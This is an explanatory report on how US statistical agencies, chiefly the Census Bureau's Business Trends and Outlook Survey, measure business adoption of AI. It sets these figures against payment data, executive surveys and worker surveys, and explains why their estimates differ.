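# What national statistical agencies can and cannot measure about AI adoption

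## How statistical offices survey business use of AI

A national statistical office is a government body that collects and publishes data on a country's people and economy. The Census Bureau is the largest in the US federal government. In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), it asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used artificial intelligence (AI). The share that answers yes is the closest thing the US government has to an official AI adoption rate.

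At the end of 2025 that share was about 18 percent. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve Board staff note, compares it with figures of 41 and 78 percent from other surveys taken in the same weeks. The 41 percent is the share of the labor force that uses generative AI, the kind that produces text or images on request, for work. It comes from the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions individuals. The 78 percent is the share of the labor force employed at firms that have adopted AI, according to executives who answered the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty.

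All three figures can be right because they measure different things. The Census Bureau counts businesses, so a bakery with three staff counts as much as a national bank. The 41 percent figure is the share of workers who use the technology themselves. The 78 percent figure is the share whose employer uses it, including workers who don't use it themselves. Firms with 250 or more employees make up less than one percent of US firms but have more than half of all employees, and they are also the heaviest users of AI. Allen thinks this explains most of the gap. Question wording, how much respondents know about their firm, and the temptation to give the answer that sounds good may also contribute.

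### Drawing a sample and reading the result

Census Bureau economist Jarmin (2026) described measuring AI's effect on the economy as the job of statistical agencies in the talk *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*. Agencies mostly do this by surveying a sample of businesses, since no office could question every business every two weeks.

A statistical office starts with a sampling frame, a list of the businesses it wants to describe, and randomly selects which ones to survey. If every business on the list has a known chance of selection, the result is a probability sample. The American Statistical Association counts this method among the major innovations of the US statistical agencies and calls it "the basis of the survey industry worldwide". A software company that polls its own customers has no such list, so nobody can work out how many other businesses each respondent represents.

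In a probability sample, each sampled business represents a known number of businesses, which statisticians call its survey weight. If an office draws one business in five, each sampled business has a weight of five. To get the adoption rate, the office adds up the weights of the businesses that said they use AI and divides by the total weight of all the businesses that answered the question.

The answers also depend on the reference period. The main AI question in BTOS covers only the last two weeks, so a firm that tried a chatbot in the spring and then stopped using it counts as a non-user in the autumn. The BTOS response rate is around 10 percent.

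Because businesses are selected at random, a different sample would have given a slightly different rate. The standard error measures how much the rate would vary from sample to sample. According to the *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Census Bureau estimates it by dividing the sample into ten groups, recomputing the rate with one group left out each time, and measuring how much the results differ. In the document's example, the estimate is 50 percent and the standard error is half a percentage point, so the 90 percent confidence interval extends 1.645 standard errors either way, from 49.2 to 50.8 percent.

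In late 2025 BTOS drew about 20,000 responses per round. For a simple random sample of that size, a rate of 18 percent has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. The Atlanta survey had 1,032 responses, so the same calculation gives its 78 percent a standard error of about 1.3 points. Weighting makes the true errors somewhat larger, but sampling error still cannot explain the gap between 18 percent and 41 percent, let alone 78 percent. The standard error does not measure systematic bias, so an office could ask a million businesses a misleading question and get a wrong answer with a tiny standard error.

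### One round of the survey, start to finish

The Census Bureau's BTOS grew out of the Small Business Pulse Survey, which the bureau set up during the coronavirus pandemic to get quick readings on a troubled economy. *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement A* (2025), the bureau's case to the White House budget office for continuing the survey, describes BTOS as the only survey of business conditions in the federal statistical system that runs every two weeks. Most of the survey's questions concern revenue, staffing, prices and demand. The bureau did not design BTOS to measure AI, but in September 2023 it added two questions asking whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks and whether it expected to in the next six months.

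Each year the bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses. It divides the sampling frame into strata, most covering one industry sector in one state, and selects the same percentage of businesses from each. Before selecting, it sorts the businesses in each stratum by metropolitan area and payroll, which spreads the sample across cities and across large and small employers. It divides the sample into six panels of about 200,000 businesses, each with a similar mix of industries and places.

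The Census Bureau surveys one panel of businesses every two weeks. Each business receives the survey once every 12 weeks, four or five times during its year in the sample, and then stays out of the sample for at least another year. The first invitation comes by letter or email, and later ones come by email only. Each has a link and a 12-character login code, and according to the bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*, the code changes every time.

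Answering is voluntary and unpaid, and the answers are confidential by law. Someone at the business fills in the form online. The bureau estimates that the standard questions, mostly tick-boxes, take ten minutes or less. Respondents generally don't need to check company records, so the AI figures depend on what one person at each firm happens to know about the rest of it. Respondents can answer the AI question with "yes", "no" or "do not know".

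The round closes at 11:59 p.m. on a Sunday. The bureau discards late answers and, because the survey runs so quickly, does not edit the rest. It adjusts the weights in two steps to account for businesses that did not reply. First, it adjusts them within each state and size band (up to 4 employees, 5 to 19, and 20 or more). If the businesses surveyed in one such cell had weights totaling 10,000, and those that replied had weights totaling 1,000, the bureau would multiply the weight of each business that replied by ten. It then makes a similar correction by sector and size band. The method removes bias to the extent that respondents use AI about as much as nonrespondents of similar size, location and industry.

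*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), a blog post that tracks the survey, gives the dates for one round. Businesses answered between October 5 and 18, 2026 about the two weeks that ended on October 4, and the Census Bureau published the figures on Thursday, October 22. Publishing a national rate 18 days after the reference period ends is very fast for official statistics.

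A business that answers "do not know" stays in the denominator, so it lowers the published rate just as a "no" would. Allen found that about 10 to 11 percent of respondents gave this answer in the last four rounds of 2025. Excluding them would have raised the rate from 18 percent to about 20 percent.

### Which businesses count

BTOS covers employer businesses (those with at least one paid employee) in the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico that have revenue of $1,000 or more. It excludes self-employed people with no employees, farms, railroads, the postal service, the central bank, investment funds and trusts, religious organizations, private households and government. Until September 2023 the bureau also excluded companies with more than one location, which account for most US employment and revenue. It added them at the same time as the AI questions, so the AI series has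 always included them.

The survey's frame is also too old to include the newest businesses. For the sample in use from July 2025 to July 2026, the Census Bureau started from its 2023 register of businesses and used newer lists only to remove those that had closed or fell outside the survey's scope. A company founded in 2025 therefore could not have entered the sample. Studies that Allen cites generally find that young firms are active users of AI, so the omission probably lowers the measured rate a little, though the bureau publishes no estimate of how much.

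Large diversified companies are missing from some of the figures. A business that operates in several sectors is counted once in the national figure but excluded from the sector figures, and one that operates in several states is excluded from the state figures. The published rate for finance, for example, therefore covers businesses that operate only in finance.

The Census Bureau labels BTOS an experimental data product. It has widened the survey's scope and changed its content in stages, using what it learned from each change to plan the next. BTOS may therefore not provide a long, unbroken series.

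### The rate since November 2025

In November 2025 the Census Bureau broadened its question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function, which began the current series. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* compiles every round since then from the bureau's files. AI use was 17.3 percent in the first round, for the two weeks to November 16, 2025, and 24.6 percent in the round for the two weeks to October 4, 2026.

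Estimates fluctuate from round to round, partly because consecutive rounds survey different panels. In health care and social assistance, the AI use rate was 18.1 percent in the first round, about 21 percent for the next five, 18.6 percent in early February 2026, and 21.8 percent in the round after that. In early May it fell again, to 20.2 percent. The three low readings were 12 weeks apart, so they came from the same panel, which most likely happened to contain health businesses that use less AI. Without the later rounds, the February drop could have been mistaken for a sign that health businesses were giving up AI.

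Averaging six consecutive rounds covers all six panels and removes most of this noise. The averages calculated from Kent Applied's table give a national rate of 17.9 percent for the 12 weeks to late January 2026, 18.9 percent for the next 12 weeks, 20.8 percent for the 12 after that, and 23.3 percent for the 12 weeks to October 4. The rate rose by 1.0, 1.9 and then 2.5 points, so adoption was speeding up. The last period coincides with a new yearly sample, which might have caused a jump, but the rate rose only from 21.5 percent in the old sample's final round to 21.8 percent in the next round.

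The bureau changed the wording again for responses collected from October 19, 2026. Following an executive order, the question now refers to "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The two rounds with that wording gave 24.2 and 25.0 percent. The second covers the two weeks to November 1 and was part of the November 19 release, which Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data* (2026) reported.

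Size makes a large difference. Willison averaged the six rounds to October 4, 2026 from the Census Bureau's own file of results by number of employees:

| Employees | Share of businesses using AI |
| --- | --- |
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, including several Census Bureau economists, describes the pattern as J-shaped: the smallest firms use AI slightly more than those just above them, and from there use rises with size. The rate for the smallest class, 23.3 percent, equals the national average over the same six rounds. The match is partly coincidence, but the two figures were bound to be close because about 57 percent of US firms have fewer than five employees. For the winter of 2025–26, *The Microstructure of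 AI Diffusion* puts AI use at 18 percent of firms, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment, which gives large employers more influence on the result.

AI use varies as much by industry as by firm size. For the survey round that closed on May 3, 2026, the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* reported that 39.7 percent of businesses in the information sector had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, around 14 percent in retail, and 19.8 percent nationally. Even in the information sector, most businesses said they had not used AI in that period or did not know. Professional, scientific and technical services also ranks near the top, with about 33 percent at the end of 2025 by Allen's calculation. Hotels and restaurants were at 8 percent. Among very large firms in the leading sectors, use had already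 reached 50 to 60 percent that winter.

### Other official surveys

The Census Bureau's *Welcome to the Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) tells respondents that BTOS is "not intended to replace more comprehensive surveys". The most comprehensive on business use of AI is the Annual Business Survey (ABS), which the bureau conducts with the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. It goes to about 300,000 firms in most years and about 850,000 every fifth year. The ABS was also the first Census Bureau survey to measure AI use, for the year 2017. The economist Kristina McElheran reported that fewer than 6 percent of firms used any of five AI-related technologies that year. *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses* (Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues, 2025) explains why the bureau wants both surveys. A large annual survey can ask detailed questions and gather facts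 about firms that researchers can compare with the firms' use of technology, but it takes a long time to collect and publish. A short, frequent survey tracks rapid change but misses subtleties.

With the AI supplement, the bureau tried to collect some of that detail at the speed of the BTOS. From November 2025 to February 2026 it added extra questions to the regular form for each of the six panels in turn, and received about 117,000 responses. The questions covered 15 business functions, from human resources to research and development, as well as training, changes to workflow, and why some businesses did not use AI. The bureau had run an earlier supplement in the winter of 2023–24, which covered only the use of AI in producing goods and services.

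Manufacturers get a specialist questionnaire, the Management and Organizational Practices Survey, which asked about digitization and predictive analytics in 2010 and 2015 and added questions on AI for 2021. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025) used detailed data on manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 to show that productivity at firms that adopted industrial AI fell at first and rose later, a J-shaped pattern that a yes-or-no question about the last two weeks could not reveal.

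In the European Union, national offices run a yearly survey of technology use in firms with ten or more employees, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes the results. The survey excludes the very small firms that make up most of the American count.

Ministries sometimes commission their own surveys. The *AI adoption survey 2026* from the UK's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, published in October 2026, covers how British businesses adopt AI, what holds them back and what effects they see. Such a survey can focus closely on a policy question, whereas a statistical office has to fit its AI questions into a form that also serves other purposes.

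### Three views of the official rate

Users of these figures disagree about their value. Some consider the official survey the right baseline because its sample is drawn at random from a near-complete list of employers and its methods are public. Allen, for example, calls BTOS the best source for the share of US businesses that have adopted AI.

Ramp, a corporate-card company, argued in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* that the survey question used until November 2025 missed AI in back-office work such as finance and customer service. It noted that the measured rate nearly doubled once the bureau changed the wording.

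Another objection is that a yes-or-no count, however accurate, measures the wrong quantity. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of their firms actively used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had made no difference to their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. On this view, a government that wants to know how AI affects the economy should ask how much firms use it and for what.

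## The case for official surveys as the baseline

Allen praises BTOS only as a measure of the share of US businesses that have adopted AI. For the share of workers who use generative AI, Allen prefers the survey of individuals, and treats the Atlanta survey's 78 percent as an upper bound on how many workers have AI tools available. The case for official surveys is strongest when limited to the share of businesses that have adopted AI.

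### Getting the denominator right

Economists who defend official surveys care most about the denominator of the adoption rate, which is all the businesses that could have used AI, including those that didn't. In *AI adoption in America*, McElheran, Li and colleagues found much less AI use in 2017 than McKinsey, Deloitte and PwC had reported from their own surveys. The consultancies' samples leaned toward large, often publicly traded companies, which are the most likely to use AI. A sample that includes the many small firms with little or no AI gives what McElheran and colleagues call the "correct denominator" for a national rate.

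Allen's breakdown of respondents shows how much survey samples can differ. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 percent of US firms. They supplied about 90 percent of BTOS responses in late 2025, but only 38 percent of responses to the Atlanta survey. Firms with 250 or more employees supplied 2 percent of BTOS responses and 27 percent of Atlanta's. Atlanta's mix suits a survey meant to describe where people work, but it is a poor basis for counting businesses.

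BTOS provides limited detail about large firms and individual states. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024) explain in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* that BTOS, unlike many Census Bureau surveys, does not select large firms more often than small ones. Only about 440 of the roughly 20,000 responses per round come from firms with 250 or more employees, so a rate of 40 percent among them has a standard error of more than two percentage points. Confidentiality rules may also prevent a state government from finding its own rate. Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, found that about 28 percent of the state-level figures are missing because publishing them might expose individual businesses.

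Researchers have also tracked AI through résumés, job advertisements and patents. Bonney and colleagues grant that this work has been valuable, but prefer BTOS because it is large, nationally representative and asks businesses directly whether they use AI. The direct question matters because patents and job advertisements reveal firms that build AI or hire specialists, but not those that only buy it, such as a dental practice that pays for a chatbot.

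Even Davis and colleagues, economists who run the competing Atlanta survey, accept part of this argument. They cite a McKinsey estimate, from a paid internet survey, that about 88 percent of businesses use AI, and warn that the people who answer such surveys may not really be executives. The Census Bureau knows which business it wrote to, though not always who filled in the form.

The bureau also tests its questions before using them, typically in two rounds, one to find problems and one to confirm that the fixes worked. When it tested the AI questions in the summer of 2023, most people understood them. Some worked in accounts and knew little about their company's technical plans, and the tests suggested that such people would choose "do not know" rather than guess. The most common difficulty was deciding what counts as AI, so the bureau added a link to a definition. Goldschlag, who co-wrote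 the 2024 paper as a Census Bureau economist, notes that academics' own surveys do not go through the same checks.

Commercial interest is another worry. Ramp's index, which counts businesses with paid AI subscriptions, stood at 48 percent in February 2026. Goldschlag objects that Ramp's customers do not represent American business without reweighting, and that a company can stop publishing its statistics whenever they are no longer profitable. Statistical agencies do not sell cards or chatbots, so they lack this commercial interest. But they answer to governments, and the switch to "Super Intelligence" in October 2026 is a reminder that political pressure can also affect a questionnaire.

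Official surveys also repeat the same question over time. BTOS kept one AI question from September 2023 until the autumn of 2025, while the measured rate of AI use rose from 3.7 percent to about 10 percent. The bureau kept the question narrow to capture significant uses of AI. If the question missed a constant share of AI users throughout, the level was too low but the growth rate was still right. This reasoning does not apply to comparisons across November 2025, when the bureau changed the wording.

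### What a larger survey can find

The ABS for 2017 could include more questions and far more firms. The Census Bureau sent it to 850,000 firms, and about 583,000 responded. McElheran and colleagues matched 573,000 of them to the Longitudinal Business Database, which tracks nearly every US employer from its first hire to its closure. Of these, 447,000 gave complete enough answers about AI. Weighting by sector, size and age made them representative of just over 4 million firms. The weighting also lowered the average firm size from 62 employees to 21, because large firms were overrepresented among the responses.

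The five technologies counted in the rate of just under 6 percent were machine learning, machine vision, natural language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles. Weighted by employment, the rate was just over 18 percent, so the wide gap between the share of firms using AI and the share of jobs at those firms already existed five years before ChatGPT. Most firms with more than 5,000 employees reported at least some use. More than a quarter of the largest firms used AI in over 25 percent of their production, compared with 2.2 percent of all firms.

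A sample this large can also reveal AI use where few would expect it. McElheran and colleagues found that more than 23 percent of medical and diagnostic laboratories and 19 percent of physicians' offices used AI, compared with nearly 16 percent of software publishers. The rate in finance, insurance and real estate was below 6 percent, although finance is now among the leading sectors.

However, the ABS is slow, and its questions change. *Measuring AI Use by U.S. Businesses* (Dinlersoz 2024) reports that the 2018 and 2021 surveys covered specific technologies, the 2019 and 2023 surveys asked about AI by name, and the 2020 survey asked only about AI in innovation. The 2023 survey covered 2020 to 2022 and again found about 6 percent of firms using AI. The bureau released that result in the fall of 2024, almost two years after ChatGPT's release.

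The official surveys don't agree with one another either. In the ABS, roughly 12 percent of manufacturers used AI in 2017. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found some AI in 22.8 percent of manufacturing plants in 2021, using a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants. Allen's figures imply that the BTOS rate for manufacturing was just under 5 percent in September 2025, and about 12 percent after the question changed. The results probably differ because the surveys count different units (plants or firms), define AI differently and ask about different periods, not because American factories gave up AI on that scale. An official survey can be a baseline for its own later rounds, but not for another survey, even one from the same agency.

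### Linking answers to business records

A government agency can match a firm's survey answers to confidential records it already holds on the firm's staff, payroll and sales. An outside pollster has no access to such records. Jarmin says agencies have a "far richer baseline infrastructure" than they had in 1999 because of two mature registers, one that follows businesses over time and another that connects workers to employers.

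*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* links the 2017 and 2021 surveys of manufacturers to records on tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses over nearly a decade. The surveys showed how much AI each plant used and how it was managed. The economists could follow the plant's performance in the records instead of relying on a manager's opinion of whether AI had helped.

In an initial comparison of plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.33 percent lower total factor productivity, which is how much a plant produces from a given amount of labor, capital and materials. The comparison controlled for many other characteristics, but it could still mislead if, for example, struggling plants were more likely to try AI.

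To deal with this, the economists used an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a plant adopts AI but, by assumption, doesn't affect its productivity in any other way. Their variable concerned AI expertise at the plant. This method increased the estimated loss to about 44 percent. The estimate applies only to plants whose decision depended on such expertise, and the economists warn against treating it as typical. Plants short of AI skills may well lack other things that affect productivity, which would undermine the assumption. The evidence that productivity fell at first is stronger than the evidence on how far it fell.

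The linked data also suggest why it fell. Plants that took up AI held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff, as one would expect during a reorganization. Among older plants, about half of the loss came from abandoning structured management practices that had previously worked. In an earlier version of the study, from April 2025, that share was about a third, so this estimate isn't settled either.

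The later gains appear in growth between 2017 and 2021. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with roughly 2 percent higher growth in labor productivity. Among firms of all ages, greater AI use was associated with 0.8 percent employment growth, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5 percent. These results cover only businesses that survived, so they exclude any that failed partly because of AI. The data also lack the exact year of adoption, so the study cannot show when losses turned into gains.

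Registers can also help cover the newest firms, which the BTOS sample misses. Every business that plans to hire must apply for an employer identification number and describe its planned activities in the application. Dinlersoz describes how researchers search these descriptions for plans to develop or use AI, which gives a monthly count of AI-related applications. Because the count measures intentions, it cannot provide an adoption rate.

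BTOS answers are not yet routinely linked to other records. In 2024 Bonney and colleagues planned to match them to the business register, which then only ran through 2021. In June 2026 Goldschlag was still urging the Census Bureau to link BTOS and the ABS to job records, so that researchers could compare hiring at firms that use AI with hiring at firms that don't. Goldschlag also urged the bureau to seek data from AI companies. The manufacturing study covers industrial AI from before ChatGPT.

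### Testing forecasts against results

The BTOS asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in the next six months, and those expectations can be checked against how many businesses report using it in later rounds.

Businesses' first forecast of their AI use was too high. In February 2024, 5.4 percent of businesses used AI, and survey answers pointed to about 6.6 percent by early fall. Allen's growth figures imply a rate of about 5.7 percent that September, so a forecast of no change would have been closer. The next year's forecast was more accurate. In early 2025, about 9 percent of businesses expected to use AI within six months, and Allen found that actual use at the end of June was in line with that.

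In the AI supplement of winter 2025–26, Bonney and colleagues found that 22 percent of firms expected to use AI within six months. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) dates the supplement from November 17 to February 8, so the six-month periods ended between mid-May and early August. AI use in the survey averaged 20.8 percent over the 12 weeks to mid-July, slightly below the forecast, and was 21.8 percent in the next round, almost matching it.

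Bonney and colleagues later forecast in a poster that adoption would be about 18 percent in April 2026 and rise to about 22 percent by fall. This forecast was too low because adoption sped up over the summer, reaching 24.6 percent in the survey round ending October 4, according to Kent Applied.

| Date of forecast | Expected to use AI within six months | Actual use about six months later |
| --- | --- | --- |
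| February 2024 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Early 2025 | 9% | about 9% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 22% | 21–22% |
| April 2026 | 22% | 24.6% |

In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels made the same comparison for 2023 to 2026 at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates US gross domestic product. They found that adoption was slower than expected at first, then briefly faster, and more recently close to expectations. TechInformed reports that professional services and finance still underestimated their own growth up to the second quarter of 2026.

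According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, forecasts came within 2 percentage points of actual use on average, with large differences between industries. A forecast of no change would typically have come within 2 points as well, because the national rate under the old question rose only about 1.6 points every six months, from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025.

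The timing of the forecasts is more persuasive. Goldschlag noticed that expected use began to climb in August 2024, about six months before actual use began to rise faster. Respondents who answered carelessly would be unlikely to predict the change that early, so respondents probably know something about their firms' plans.

None of this shows that the level is right. Suppose 36 percent of businesses had used AI last winter, but half of them did not report it. BTOS would have shown 18 percent. If true use had then risen to 44 percent and half had again gone unreported, the survey would have shown 22 percent, which matches the forecast but is half the true rate. Nonresponse could cause a steady error of this kind, because the roughly nine in ten businesses that don't respond are missing from both the forecast and the result.

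The survey question changed in November 2025, and the new wording raised the measured rate of AI use by about seven points. Forecasts matched results in early 2025 under the old wording and came close in 2026 under the new one, so their accuracy does not show which wording comes closer to the true share of businesses that use AI.

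## The case that official surveys undercount AI use

Almost every other measure of AI use at work is higher than the official rate, and this was already true in 2024. Crane, Green and Soto (2025), in *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace*, reviewed 16 surveys for the Federal Reserve Board. As of mid-2024, estimates of AI adoption ranged from about 5 to about 40 percent. Surveys of workers gave 20 to 40 percent. Surveys of firms covered the whole range, with BTOS at the bottom. Crane and colleagues attributed part of the spread to differences in method, and found rapid growth in all the series that tracked AI use over time.

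The estimates have risen since then but still differ widely, ranging in 2025 from 18 percent in BTOS to 88 percent in McKinsey's survey. People who think the official rate is too low doubt that so many other measures could all be wrong in the same direction. That could happen if those measures all rely on the kinds of firms that adopt AI early.

### What companies pay for

Ramp has argued since early 2025 that the government's figure is far too low, based on business payments rather than survey answers. Each month the company searches its card and bill-payment customers' receipts and invoices for AI products, by merchant name and line item, and counts a business as an adopter if it paid for one that month. Ramp (2026) found that 55.9 percent of the more than 85,000 US businesses in its sample counted as adopters in September 2026. Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reported 56.8 percent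 for October in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. The BTOS rate at the start of October was 24.6 percent, less than half Ramp's figure.

Survey answers depend on what one respondent knows about the rest of the company and what that person thinks counts as AI, while payment records don't. Ramp quotes a Census Bureau document about interviews in which some respondents first said they didn't use AI, then turned out to be using it to hire staff, manage projects or do the accounts. The bureau broadened its question partly for this reason, but most of the gap between the survey and payment figures remains.

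Ramp thinks that even its own figure is too low, because it can't see AI that companies don't pay for. Employees use free chatbots or personal accounts. Some firms get Google's Gemini free with their office software, and only 4.3 percent of Ramp's customers paid Google for AI in December 2025. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, points out that the index also misses AI features built into other software. Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that it misses purchases customers make outside Ramp, too. The index could also overstate adoption, because it counts companies that pay for subscriptions nobody uses.

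The bigger problem is that Ramp's customers are probably not typical businesses. Critics say that firms which choose an AI-oriented finance platform were likely to buy AI anyway, and Ramp (2025) called this "a fair criticism". Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, accept that their sample of Ramp customers probably leans toward technology-minded firms and office work. Their figures imply that about 16 percent of the 21,559 customers they linked to employment records had venture capital backing, which very few American businesses ever get. They also left out firms with fewer than five employees.

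The reweighting that Goldschlag asks for, with more weight for small firms and less technical industries, would not bring Ramp's figure down to the official one. Ramp's rate for small businesses alone was 50.0 percent in September 2026, which is higher than the BTOS rate for firms with 250 or more employees (40.7 percent). The lowest of the seven sectors in Ramp's published table, hotels and restaurants, was at 33.0 percent, which is above the BTOS rate for all businesses. The gap is wide in every sector for which figures from both sources are at hand:

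| Sector | Ramp, September 2026 | BTOS, round closing May 3, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| Finance and insurance | 73.7% | 33.9% |
| Retail | 49.9% | about 14% |
| Health care | 42.5% | 20.2% |
| All businesses | 55.9% | 19.8% |

The national BTOS rate rose by about five points between the two dates, far too little to explain these differences. So either Ramp's customers buy AI much more often than other firms of the same size in the same industry, or many businesses that pay for AI tell the Census Bureau that they don't use it. Both are probably true to some extent, but the published figures aren't enough to determine how much each contributes. The bureau could find out by matching Ramp's customer records to those firms' survey answers.

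The definition of an adopter also matters. A firm counts as an adopter in the monthly index if it makes one payment of any size. Kharazian and colleagues wanted to exclude one-off experiments, so they required at least $100 a month for three months in a row. Of their 21,559 firms, 5,633, or 26 percent, met that test. This suggests that many of the adopters in the monthly index spend very little, although 26 percent is too low to serve as an adoption rate because the researchers also dropped firms that had started buying AI before Ramp had enough earlier records on them.

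Ramp's customer base grew from about 30,000 businesses in the spring 2025 index to more than 85,000 in the autumn of 2026, so some of the change in its rate may come from new customers. Ramp also revised its method during that period. Even so, its trend resembles the official one, and the two sources differ much more in level than in direction. Between December 2025 and September 2026, Ramp's rate rose by about nine points, from 46.6 percent, while the BTOS rate rose by about seven.

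Some claims go well beyond the data. According to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, the share of businesses using AI is "rapidly approaching 100%". Yet in September 2026, 44 percent of Ramp's customers made no payment for AI that Ramp could see, and the share that did was rising by a percentage point a month or less. The claim could be true only if nearly all of the remaining firms were using free tools or paying in some other way. In October 2026, the FRED Blog announced that the St. Louis Fed had added 14 of Ramp's series to its public database, and summarized them as showing that more than half "of all businesses" had paid for AI, although the figure covers only Ramp's customers.

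### What executives report

Economists who survey executives have a different worry, that the person who fills in an official survey may not know what the rest of the company does. Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives know their own firms best and have good reason to be well informed about AI.

Yotzov and colleagues take their American data from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Atlanta Fed has run since 2014. It now gets about 1,000 responses a month. The Atlanta Fed identifies executives from public and commercial sources, telephones them to confirm their job and employer, and adds them to a standing panel. About 70 percent of respondents are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. Respondents are unpaid, which the researchers consider a strength because, by one estimate, impostors can make up as many as 80 percent of respondents in paid online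 surveys.

The Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia run similar panels. Between November 2025 and January 2026, these three panels and the US one asked executives which technologies on a shared list their firms were currently using. The list included text generation with large language models (the technology behind chatbots), visual content creation, data processing with machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles. A firm counted as an AI user if its executive chose any item. By this measure, 78 percent of firms used AI in the US, 71 percent in the UK, 65 percent in Germany and 59 percent in Australia.

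The overall figure of 69 percent is an average weighted by the number of responses from each country. Germany supplied about 2,500 of the nearly 6,000 responses, so it counts for more than the US. The average describes the executives who took part and is not an estimate of the rate for the four economies combined.

Respondents who did not know whether their business used AI could explain only part of the gap between BTOS and the executive surveys. If every business that answered "do not know" in late 2025 had been using AI, the official rate would have been about 29 percent instead of 18. Such respondents could explain more of the gap only if many of them had answered "no" instead of "do not know," which the Census Bureau's tests suggested was unlikely.

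The list of technologies explains another part of the gap. Allen puts the Atlanta survey's figure for large language models alone at 54 percent, so 24 of the 78 points come from firms that use only other kinds of AI. A BTOS respondent at a firm with an industrial robot or a sales-forecasting program may not think of either as AI. Weighting by employment also explains only part of the gap, because Bonney and colleagues got only 32 percent when they weighted BTOS the same way.

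Executives who agree to answer a central bank's questions every month may also differ from other executives. Yotzov and colleagues defend their panels by showing that reported sales and employment in the US and UK have tracked national statistics for about a decade, and that the executives forecast their own firms' growth well. This is good evidence that the executives answer carefully, but weaker evidence about AI, because a panel could match the economy on sales growth and still contain too many AI enthusiasts. A firm can also look up its sales in its accounts, whereas whether it is "using AI" is partly a matter of judgment.

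Allen suggests that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use because it makes a firm look efficient. A few years ago, when companies worried about the security of the new tools, leaders may have felt pressure not to report it. Executives are more optimistic than their staff about AI's effect on efficiency. In the US, they expected AI to raise productivity by 2.3 percent over three years, while employees expected 0.9 percent, according to the NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026). But about nine in ten of the same executives said AI had made no difference to productivity so far. If they had wanted to impress the Atlanta Fed, they would probably have claimed a gain, so they are more likely to have defined use broadly than to have invented it.

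Other surveys of business leaders give different figures for AI use, even within the same country and year. In the Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026), two-thirds of 313 Texas executives said in May 2026 that their firm was using AI, up from 59 percent a year earlier but unchanged since December. In Britain, Yotzov and colleagues cite an Institute of Directors survey that put business use at 49 percent in 2025. Their own British panel gave 61 percent early that year and 71 percent by the winter.

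Even people who have agreed to join a survey panel may not answer a given survey. The Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix* describes a survey of finance chiefs, run with Duke University and the Atlanta Fed, that received 602 responses from a panel of about 2,500, or roughly a quarter.

Consultancies report the highest rates of AI use, but these rates are the least useful for estimating how many businesses use it. Benaich describes McKinsey's 2026 survey, which ran from May 4 to June 8 and had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries. Nearly nine in ten said their organization regularly used AI in at least one business function, but 36 percent of respondents worked at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP, which adjusts for the mix of countries but not for the mix of large and small firms.

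A rate of nearly 90 percent is believable for very large organizations, which can answer yes if a single department uses AI. It is almost no help in estimating use among small businesses, such as a plumbing firm with six employees.

### What workers report

Surveys of workers don't need anyone to answer for the firm. The Real-Time Population Survey is a quarterly online survey of adults aged 18 to 64. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, publish the share of employed respondents who answer yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The 41 percent figure for November 2025 comes from this series and was up almost ten percentage points in a year. Thirty-five percent had used generative AI for work in the previous week. By the second quarter of 2026 the weekly figure was nearly 40 percent, according to Poleg (2026).

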